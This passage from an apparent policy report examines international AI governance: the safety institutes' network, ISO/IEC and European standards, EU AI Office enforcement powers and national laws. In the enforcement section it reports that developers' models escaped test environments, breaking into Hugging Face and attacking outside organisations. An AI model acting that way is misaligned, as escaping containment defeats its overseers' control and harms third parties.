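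Authorship is an imperfect guide to influence, though. As coordinator, Britain had promised to lead in turning the February consensus into detailed guidance, which gave it a say over what to keep and leave out. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) records that Australia's institute also contributed, only weeks after it became operational. The Americans may also have learned from others, since their draft came out more than a year after the pilot in which British and Singaporean testers helped work out why results differ. Outsiders can't tell who changed whose mind without seeing the successive drafts.

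### What the United States wants

The US government has been unusually frank about its aims. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says the US centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The centre takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits the centre with founding the Network and says the February consensus reflects many of its own efforts, including the draft that the July guidance later built on.

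American testers did less of the joint work. They helped to lead the pilot, but neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues list the United States among the participants in the later exercises. The cyber strand still used the US centre's version of a public set of hacking challenges, so the United States has kept a good deal of influence over methods while leaving most of the translating and judging to others.

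CSIS argued in 2024 that a seat in the Network would be worth having because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies, and the EU's AI Office might use them in writing its code of practice for developers. Membership let the US government argue for its preferred methods before the EU gave any of them legal force. This is agenda setting, which Nye counted as soft power, but it is partly meant to protect American companies from other countries' hard power.

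Keegan McBride warned that Washington might see a British-led network as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That warning looks less convincing because the Network's guidance starts from an American text and places no demands on the companies that build frontier models.

American membership benefits middle powers because methods that the US centre helped to write are more likely to be used by the testers, including those in Washington, who have access to the most models. In return, the other members have so far limited themselves to questions of method. In 2024, Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network also work towards consensus on companies' safety frameworks, which would have brought the members closer to judging how developers behave.

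### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Institutes also cooperate in pairs, where they can share what they would not give to all ten members. CSIS recorded several early arrangements. In April 2024 the United States signed a memorandum with Britain on close collaboration and began a dialogue with the EU's AI Office about developing evaluation tools. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France. Under such agreements, institutes can share tests and findings and exchange staff.

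Britain and the United States have gone furthest with joint testing, which has included unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models. Other pairs of countries seem to have done less. For example, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

Findings are harder to share than methods. CSIS warned that institutes might face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models, and a developer that gives one government access has not agreed to inform others. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by using open-weight models. Britain's findings about unreleased models are much more useful to a country such as Germany, but Britain may not be free to share them. Britain's 2026 agreements with Australia and Germany will matter most if they let the partners see such findings before a model's release. Otherwise, they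 will mainly help the partners do their own testing.

*Safer together* calls exchanges of personnel crucial. A visiting tester can learn things that a report leaves out, such as how to tell whether the model or the test has failed. But an announcement that two institutes will exchange staff doesn't show how large the exchange is, so outsiders should ask how many people went, for how long and what they worked on. Jade Leung's 2025 trip to Australia was only a visit, but it is better documented than many formal promises of cooperation.

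The article also recommends crosswalks, which map one country's framework onto another's. Singapore and NIST have already made one for AI Verify. Making a crosswalk requires no secret information or visiting staff, so a commitment to make one is one of the easier ones to keep and to check.

Partnerships between two institutes tend to favour those that already have something to offer. Britain has experienced testers and, at times, early knowledge of American models, and it now has partners in North America, Europe and Australia. A country without such testers or knowledge depends more on what the whole Network shares.

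### Kenya and the countries outside

Kenya is the Network's only African member. When the Network was founded, CSIS noted that Kenya had not clearly said whether it would set up an institute. Almost a year later, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reported that Africa still had no dedicated AI safety institute. It also cited a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

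Kenya has nevertheless contributed to the Network's testing. It took part in both exercises that tested models in Kiswahili. For the exercise on agents, it wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, with accompanying simulated tools. Most of the other tasks came from existing public datasets. Kenya added something the larger institutes had not, but its tasks were a small share of the total, and it has not led an exercise.

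Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western governments and companies dominate AI rule-making and often push aside poorer countries' priorities. By the "Global Majority" they mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They see a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries in the efforts that produced the summits and safety institutes. They think these countries should help create agreements rather than sign texts that others have drafted, and they propose rotating leadership and regional working groups with real decision-making power.

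Okolo and Raji write about AI governance in general and mention safety institutes only in passing. They do not assess the Network, but their standard is easy to apply to it. Kenya helped create one of the tests, but the July guidance builds on an American draft and Britain coordinates the group. The chair has passed from one rich country to another. If Kenya became chair without gaining more staff, it could still have little control.

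Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* makes a related criticism of what the institutes look for. It argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm when used in different circumstances. For example, tests for help with biological weapons would not detect a wrong automated decision in a public service. Singapore's proposal to test whole systems in realistic settings would partly answer this objection, but the tests would still miss local harms unless people who knew the setting helped design them.

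The main argument for keeping the Network small is that a small group works faster. CSIS thought developing countries could bring new insight into AI's risks, but warned that a larger membership could dilute the Network's "nimbleness and consensus" and that countries without enough expertise would make it harder to work together. It suggested that new members first show they could contribute, and that other countries take part through bodies such as the G20.

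The Network's record only partly supports this reply. Three institutes completed the pilot in about two months, which suggests that small teams are quick. But ten members took twenty months to finish their first guidance, so excluding most countries did not make the Network fast. Members can also choose which projects to join, so a new member need not slow down an exercise it doesn't join, although size is a bigger problem for texts that everyone must approve.

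A wider membership would improve the Network's multilingual testing. The second exercise showed that prompts had to be adapted to each language's culture, not just translated literally. The Network can hire translators, but an institute in Nigeria or Indonesia would also know which frauds are common there and which answers would break local law.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports on the launch of a research network separate from the institutes' Network. The new network's plans include multilingual benchmarks and a taxonomy of gender-related safety risks. If the institutes adopted those benchmarks, countries outside their Network could influence its tests.

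## Does taking part in standards bodies bring influence?

Evaluators can use or ignore the guidance that the institutes' Network published in July 2026. Technical standards are voluntary too, but buyers can write them into contracts and lawmakers can refer to them, so a testing method may be used more widely once a standards body adopts it. Standards bodies also give smaller countries a formal vote equal to that of the United States or China, while the Network and the G7 do not.

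### How an international AI standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both private organisations, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating members. The hosts of the committee's April 2026 meeting expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to attend, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

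A project begins when a national body proposes a title, a scope and usually an outline. At least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the proposal, and at least five must promise to send experts. A working group then writes the text. Its experts represent themselves, not their countries, and the group's leader, called the convenor, judges when they have reached agreement. One or more editors maintain the draft and suggest how to handle each comment.

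The draft then goes back to the national bodies, which comment and vote. A technical specification, a lighter kind of standard for subjects that are still developing, needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members that vote. A full international standard must also pass a vote of the wider ISO and IEC membership, which fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

Safety institutes have no seats of their own in this process. Other organisations can become liaisons, which lets them read documents and contribute without a vote. ISO's June 2026 list of liaisons to SC 42 includes the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and the World Economic Forum, but not the institutes' Network. An institute that wants its methods in a standard therefore has to persuade its national standards body to send the institute's staff or propose its text.

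### Who holds the posts

The chair and secretariat in this table come from ISO's June 2026 entry for the committee. The convenors come from a November 2024 list from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), so some may have changed since.

| Post | Country |
|---|---|
| Chair, until the end of 2027 | United States |
| Secretariat | United States |
| Convenor, foundational standards | Canada |
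| Convenor, data | United States |
| Convenor, trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Convenor, use cases and applications | Japan |
| Convenor, computational approaches | China |
| Convenors, testing | Britain (both) |
| Convenor, health | Japan |
| Convenor, functional safety | Italy |
| Convenors, language processing | France and South Africa |
| Convenors, conformity assessment | Switzerland and Australia |

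The United States holds the two top posts, but countries other than the US and China hold 11 of the 13 convenorships. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also manages the parent committee, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's papers for a May 2026 meeting. A secretariat runs ballots, circulates documents and learns of disputes early. ISO's rules require it to act neutrally, so it has more influence over the timetable than the content.

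Convenors have more say over content, because they decide how long a group discusses an objection and when to move on. Editors probably have even more, because once a draft exists, its wording stays unless someone proposes an alternative and wins support for it. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 documents, none of which had an American editor. Four had British editors, two had German editors, two had French editors, and India, Japan and China had one each.

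One of the German-edited documents became ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms of AI. Later projects use its vocabulary, so the people who drafted it influenced how other committees describe AI, even if nobody outside those committees knows the document exists.

The number of experts a country sends also matters. A country can send written comments without attending, but nobody will be there to defend them or suggest a compromise when the group discusses them. SC 42 had ten working groups in November 2024, counting those shared with other committees, which is more than one expert could follow.

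Nationality is only a rough guide to whose interests an official represents. Stuart Reid, one of the testing group's two British convenors, is also technical director of STA Testing Consulting. ETRI, the South Korean state laboratory that houses the country's safety institute, describes the company as one of its start-ups. Reid also co-edited South Korea's main AI testing standard.

### Singapore's testing standard

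Singapore says it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a technical specification for testing systems that generate text from written prompts. The specification covers benchmarks and red-teaming. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore say it builds on AI Verify and a later guide to testing applications based on language models.

Britain's standards body, BSI, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. The proposal argues that current methods are fragmented and that companies want consistent ones. It cites the safety institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025, Japan's guide to red-teaming, Singapore's Project Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as examples of good practice. This is the clearest case so far of the institutes' work entering the formal standards process.

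The proposal has moved slowly since then:

- **10 June 2025:** Voting on the new project closed, as Serbia's standards institute recorded in ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*.
- **12 September 2025:** Work began in the testing group that Britain convenes, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the project.
- **April 2026:** Singapore hosted SC 42's plenary meeting, the first in Southeast Asia, and publicised the proposal as the first international standard of its kind.
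- **June 2026:** ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means that the committee had registered it as new work. The German entry had not moved past this stage in July.

More than a year after the members' vote, the text had therefore not reached the stage where national bodies comment on a full committee draft. Singapore has secured a project with a scope it likes, but other countries can still rewrite the contents.

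### South Korea's finished standard

South Korea has got further. Jeon Jong-hong, a researcher at ETRI, first proposed ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, and edited it with Reid. ISO and IEC published it on 3 November 2025. It adapts existing software-testing standards to AI by adding, for example, tests of training data, tests for bias and checks on whether a system's performance declines in use.

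The work took more than five years and drew on AI medical device research projects that the food and drug safety ministry supported from 2020 to 2025. South Korea could therefore keep the same people on the subject throughout the procedure, long before it had a safety institute.

ETRI calls the standard the "skeleton" for testing AI worldwide. That description is promotional, but the standard has at least become the basis for further work in SC 42, including Singapore's proposal. Jeon is also editing the next part, which covers red-teaming. Work on it began in spring 2025, and it is due in December 2027. In August 2026, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for that part, listed it at the same early stage as Singapore's proposal.

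### How a voluntary standard gains force

Public buyers can make a standard a condition of sale by requiring suppliers to follow it, for example by asking bidders for a certificate. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, participating governments should base technical specifications on international standards where these exist and are appropriate. Singapore has adopted as a national standard ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and has set up a programme to accredit the bodies that certify companies against it.

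Trade law also favors international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their product rules on relevant international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If Indonesia wanted to regulate how companies test AI products, it would have a legal reason to start with an SC 42 standard instead of writing its own. However, the agreement covers goods, and how far it applies to AI sold as an online service is unsettled.

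The European Union goes further than either. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised" standard that fills in the details of a law. It then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that authorities then presume a company following the standard complies with the matching parts of the law. A company may choose another method, but it then has to demonstrate that it meets the law, so most will find following the standard cheaper and safer.

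### The European standards for the AI Act

Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the European Commission asked them for standards on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

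CEN and CENELEC (2025) tried to speed up the work with a temporary exception. If national members approved a draft at the "enquiry" stage, when they comment and vote, the draft could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. The first finished standard, on quality management, apparently did not skip the final vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, records a formal approval vote that closed in June 2026.

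| Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted in July; legal effect since 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft, sent to enquiry in May |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft, sent to enquiry in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 (prEN 18229-1) | Draft, sent to enquiry in May; publication planned for May 2027 |

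The date of legal effect comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The draft dates come from CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. JTC 21 also has many smaller projects. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development, but most of the published ones have no special legal status.

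The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of compliance as a standard would. Standards bodies have therefore had the least influence on the part of EU law that matters most for frontier developers.

An international standard does not automatically enter EU law. SC 42 and JTC 21 have an agreement that lets them develop standards jointly, and SC 42 published its management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. JTC 21 still wrote a separate quality management standard for the AI Act. ETRI's suggestion that its testing standard supplies methods the AI Act requires is premature, because only the Commission can give a standard that status.

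### The case for involving safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that the institutes were well placed to help write standards because they have technical experts inside government, work with foreign counterparts and can bring together a country's companies and researchers. The institutes had taken little part until then, and most AI standards dealt with terminology and general risk management rather than the most capable models.

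The paper compared three groups of countries that could write standards together. The signatories of the Seoul Declaration would be quick and expert but would lack legitimacy elsewhere, so they could set safety thresholds for themselves. A group with both the United States and China could agree on basic matters such as how to respond to incidents. SC 42 would bring in the most countries, but the paper rated it low on speed and expertise and described it as best for subjects that need wide participation. The three could work in parallel, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

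The first group has produced guidance but no thresholds. The second has not appeared, at least among the institutes, because China is outside their Network. Singapore instead took the institutes' methods to SC 42, the forum that the paper predicted would be slowest, where American and Chinese delegates already work together. That choice makes sense for a country that wants its methods accepted in both Washington and Beijing, since a Network document would have been quicker but written without China's participation.

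### Standards take years, models change in months

Work on South Korea's testing standard began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the standard leaves the testing of generative AI to later parts. Singapore's proposal covers systems that answer prompts with text, but by July 2025 the institutes were running joint tests on agents. ISO usually reviews its standards every five years, although a committee can start a revision earlier.

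European standards are no quicker. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission estimates an average of six years per standard and hopes to cut this to four with changes it proposed in October 2026. Developers would still release several generations of frontier models in four years. The proposal would also let the Commission rely more on specifications from outside the European standards bodies, which could help a country or an institute that has already written one. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal.

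Standards writers can describe methods that outlast any particular model. Singapore's proposal explains what a tester should consider but leaves out figures such as the minimum number of prompts. This should help it last, but also makes it less exact. A standard without such details might require testers to record the choices that made the institutes' scores differ in their pilot exercise, but it would not make the scores agree.

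### Companies and small states

Companies supply many of the experts who write standards. In *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants in JTC 21. It classed 55% as working for companies or consultancies, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, according to the group's questions to the European Commission (2025).

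The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its count cannot be confirmed from official figures. In August 2025 the Commission department responsible for AI replied to a request for documents that it had none showing who the experts worked for. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

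Companies have good reasons to take part in standards bodies. They know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards, and a standard that engineers find unworkable would protect nobody. But companies also benefit from requirements they already meet, so a government can have a national expert on a committee without having anyone there who represents the public interest. This strengthens the case for sending staff from safety institutes, who understand the technology and have no product to sell.

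An equal vote gives less influence to countries that cannot take part in the drafting. If the hosts' estimates were right, an average of about seven experts per national body came to the April 2026 meeting, and many of them probably belonged to large delegations. Of the 25 participating members listed for the parent committee's May meeting, only Nigeria and South Africa are African. Singapore and ANSI trained officials from Southeast Asian countries alongside the April meeting, and ISO held a workshop for 15 countries. Training helps people follow the debate, but their governments still have to pay for them to attend meetings for years.

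Singapore shows that a small country can gain influence through standards bodies if it is rich and focuses on one subject. South Africa's convenorship suggests that a less wealthy country can also win a post, although it leads that group jointly with France.

### Whose text do others use?

Among the countries that began with their own testing proposal, South Korea has the best claim to influence. Its text is finished, SC 42 is building on it, and the same researcher is editing the next part. However, there is no evidence that many companies or regulators use it to test AI systems. Singapore has influenced the agenda and the scope of a standard, but does not yet have a published text.

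Britain and Germany gained influence earlier and less visibly, through the editors of basic documents, and Britain also gained it by leading the testing group. Most of this influence came from BSI, DIN and the experts they sent, and some of it predates the safety institutes by years. The British institute's own contribution was Inspect, which Singapore's proposal cites. Japan leads two groups, and the proposal also uses the Japanese institute's red-teaming guide as a model.

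Among these powers, only the EU has made an AI standard affect how companies comply with a law, and it did so as a lawmaker with a large market.

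## Do legal powers bring more influence than expertise?

The EU can now use legal powers as well as standards to influence AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents, examine its models and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Britain's institute has none of these powers, but it has a longer record of finding flaws that developers then fixed. The two records are hard to compare because the EU's powers are only four months old and matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate, whereas the British institute depends on developers agreeing to cooperate.

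### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as keeping technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The EU threshold is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

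Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It now has the powers that Christoph describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The AI Office can require documents, including reports on a model and summaries of its training data. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, and can demand access, including to source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

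The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer an information request, and the rules apply wherever a company has its headquarters.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Older models also have a transitional period, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In a more formal dialogue, a developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of issuing an order. A developer might therefore change a model to avoid an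 order, so a count of fines and orders would understate the law's effect.

### The code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. The EU published the code in July 2025, after nearly a year of drafting led by AI scientists and researchers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and covers transparency, copyright and safety. Developers that do not sign it must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this in another way.

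Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta did not. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and to send other developers more requests for information. The code's safety chapter covers risks including major accidents, loss of control over AI, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also includes uplift studies, which the British institute's approach to evaluations is the only other document examined by Schwab and colleagues to include.

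Even in the EU, the most detailed rules apply only to companies that accepted them. EU lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which could have extended the code to all companies. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) expected the code's success to depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

The EU's capacity to supervise AI models is a weakness. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has hired METR, an American evaluation group, to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI. Legal power still depends on expertise, because a regulator that cannot judge the quality of a developer's tests has to take the company's word for it.

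### The first enforcement case

The AI Office's first test came from accidents during developers' own evaluations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October.

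*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Getting two frontier developers to answer questions shows some influence so far, but they might have answered without a legal duty to do so.

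The Commission may not have authority over these incidents, because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed its scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers such testing, the AI Office will have the least power before a model's release, which is when the British institute has done its most useful work.

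The EU's efforts to examine Anthropic's Mythos models do not yet show what the new powers can achieve. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 a month after the powers took effect, but the talks had started earlier, and the powers belong to the AI Office, not ENISA.

The lack of fines so far is not good evidence that the AI Office is weak. Christoph compares the Office's record with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. The Commission had more staff for that work, though, and long experience of enforcing competition law.

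### How twenty jurisdictions compare

Few other governments have given themselves comparable powers. For their August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance in twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked at four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating or verifying models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. Language models helped extract most of the records, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

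The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Britain has twelve, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none of them imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Binding law is scarcest for evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are binding. Ninety let organisations assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without defining what counts as passing.

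Schwab and colleagues conclude that only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But in their detailed findings, they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The 22% figure is therefore safer to rely on than their claim about the EU.

They sort the main approaches to evaluation into four groups:

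| Approach | Where | What a developer has to do | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | EU | Test models with systemic risk | The AI Office can require changes or impose fines |
| Government testing | Britain, Japan, Canada | Nothing, unless it agrees or sells to the Japanese government | The testers report what they found |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Nothing | The company decides |
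| Borrowed authority | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Satisfy the agencies and regulated firms that use its products | A buyer or supervisor can act within its existing powers |

The study's main limitation is that it covers what the documents require, not what companies do. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's AI guidance is not law either, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Advice can therefore strongly influence a company when the adviser controls something it needs, but most safety institutes have no such control over developers in San Francisco.

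The method also favours the EU, because the researchers built their framework partly from the AI Act. They left out defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished powers over AI companies.

### Does the Brussels effect work for AI?

A law has more influence if companies follow it beyond the lawmaker's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, according to *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The EU's market is too valuable for most large companies to leave. If making two versions of a product costs more than following the EU's rules everywhere, a company will sell the European version worldwide. In a separate form of the effect, foreign governments may copy EU laws.

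Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes the Brussels effect from the direct application of some EU laws to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. OpenAI's compliance with the AI Act for its European customers would only show that the Act applies to it. It would be evidence of a Brussels effect on companies if OpenAI gave customers in Brazil or Japan the same protection when nothing there required it.

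Governments have mostly not copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the Act, and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has lapsed, and Brazil's was still before its legislature in July 2026. Chile's government proposed a text close to the Act, but experts there told Schwab and colleagues they did not expect it to advance in its present form. None of the other jurisdictions in the study has adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name.

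But copying may be too narrow a measure of influence. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with the idea that the Act is one of several approaches that governments can compare and learn from. A country might then adopt a single European idea and reject the rest. That would be closer to soft power, since the country would not be adopting the idea to keep access to a market.

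Analysts disagree about whether AI companies would follow EU rules outside Europe, because they disagree about what companies would have to change to comply. Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* predicted that most large American firms would comply even at home, because running two compliance processes, and perhaps training two models, would cost more. Christoph disagrees in an April 2026 essay that Schwab and colleagues summarise. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures, since the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model.

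By contrast, Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, expects the EU's code of practice to become the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to each product built on it, and adapting a model for every market would be expensive.

The two disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. But he thinks the EU can shape practice only if it specifies those requirements early enough. They still disagree about how much of the code a developer can satisfy without changing the model that everyone uses.

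Whether a developer applies EU rules worldwide can depend on how much it costs to treat Europe separately, as two examples with invented figures show. Suppose that producing European-standard documents for the rest of the world would cost a developer €3 million, while keeping two sets of documents would cost €500,000. The developer would keep two sets. Now suppose the EU requires a change in training that would lose the developer €20 million in sales elsewhere, while training a second model would cost €100 million. The developer would sell the European model everywhere.

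Many safeguards fall between these cases. A filter that blocks dangerous answers can sit outside the model, so a developer could easily switch it on for Europe alone. Test results are harder to confine to one market. If a test that the EU requires reveals a dangerous capability, the developer would struggle to justify protecting only Europeans from it. The code's testing requirements may therefore have more effect abroad than its safeguard requirements. A developer could also avoid the rules by releasing a model late in Europe or not at all, in which case the EU would change who can use the model but not how it behaves.

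### The case for a British regulator

Britain has considered legal powers of its own for years, and at the end of 2024 the government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) thought a well-designed law could make Britain a leader, partly through a "London Effect" on foreign companies. They suggested that the law cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain, while relying on trustworthy foreign regulators where possible. By July 2026 Britain still had no such law, and a minister said only that he did not rule one out.

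That month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, called for a dedicated AI regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it wanted the regulator to be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identifies harm. It praised the UK institute's technical skill but argued that relying on companies' cooperation, without a link to regulatory action, left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

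Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, which strengthened this argument. A regulator with the proposed powers could have demanded the model before Anthropic sold it in Britain. Anthropic might have refused and kept the model out of the country, since Britain is a smaller market to lose than the EU. The American government may also have a say in who sees these models, and a British law cannot compel it. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers gave MPs this warning in July. At about the same time, a parliamentary committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies.

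The main argument against compulsion is that it would damage the trust that voluntary access depends on. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could hardly make the company's engineers work with the testers as closely as OpenAI's did, or point out where they suspect a weakness. If findings could lead to penalties, lawyers might insist on checking everything engineers said. Caputo and colleagues thought the cooperative approach had been effective and wanted the institute to become an arm's-length body, though they left open whether a separate regulator should supplement it.

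Separating the testers from the regulator would answer part of this objection. The institute could keep its agreements with developers, and the regulator would step in only when a developer refused access or ignored a serious finding. But developers would still worry about what the testers told the regulator, as they may in Germany and Australia.

The EU offers some evidence that legal powers and cooperation can coexist. Developers signed the code and took part in technical dialogues with the AI Office knowing it would soon be able to fine them. The evidence is limited because most of those dialogues took place before the powers took effect, and talking to a regulator is easier than letting it test an unfinished product for weaknesses. The trust argument would gain support if developers shared less with the AI Office after August 2026 than before, or less than they share with the British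 institute.

### South Korea's law as a test

South Korea is a useful test because it has written binding rules without the EU's large market. It enacted its framework law on AI in January 2025 and added the details by decree a year later. The law requires companies that develop or provide AI to assess and manage its risks. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in their sample to have created binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI on their own initiative.

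The decree's special category for the most capable models includes a model only if its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it is state of the art and it meets a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the South Korean category. Schwab and colleagues found no developer based in South Korea above the South Korean threshold, so in July 2026 the country's strictest definition can have covered only foreign models, whose developers it has the least power over.

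The law does not mention loss of control or weapons of mass destruction, and it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting rule that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In the summer of 2026, the government was consulting on further rules for the most capable models. South Korea's safety institute has no enforcement powers, so the country, like Britain, keeps testing separate from enforcement.

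There is little sign yet that the law has brought South Korea influence. Japan, Singapore and India still rely mainly on voluntary measures, and the G7 discussed frontier AI in October 2026 without South Korea. No foreign developer is known to have changed a model because of the law. The law is too new for this evidence to count heavily against it, but passing a binding law has evidently not been enough to make others follow.

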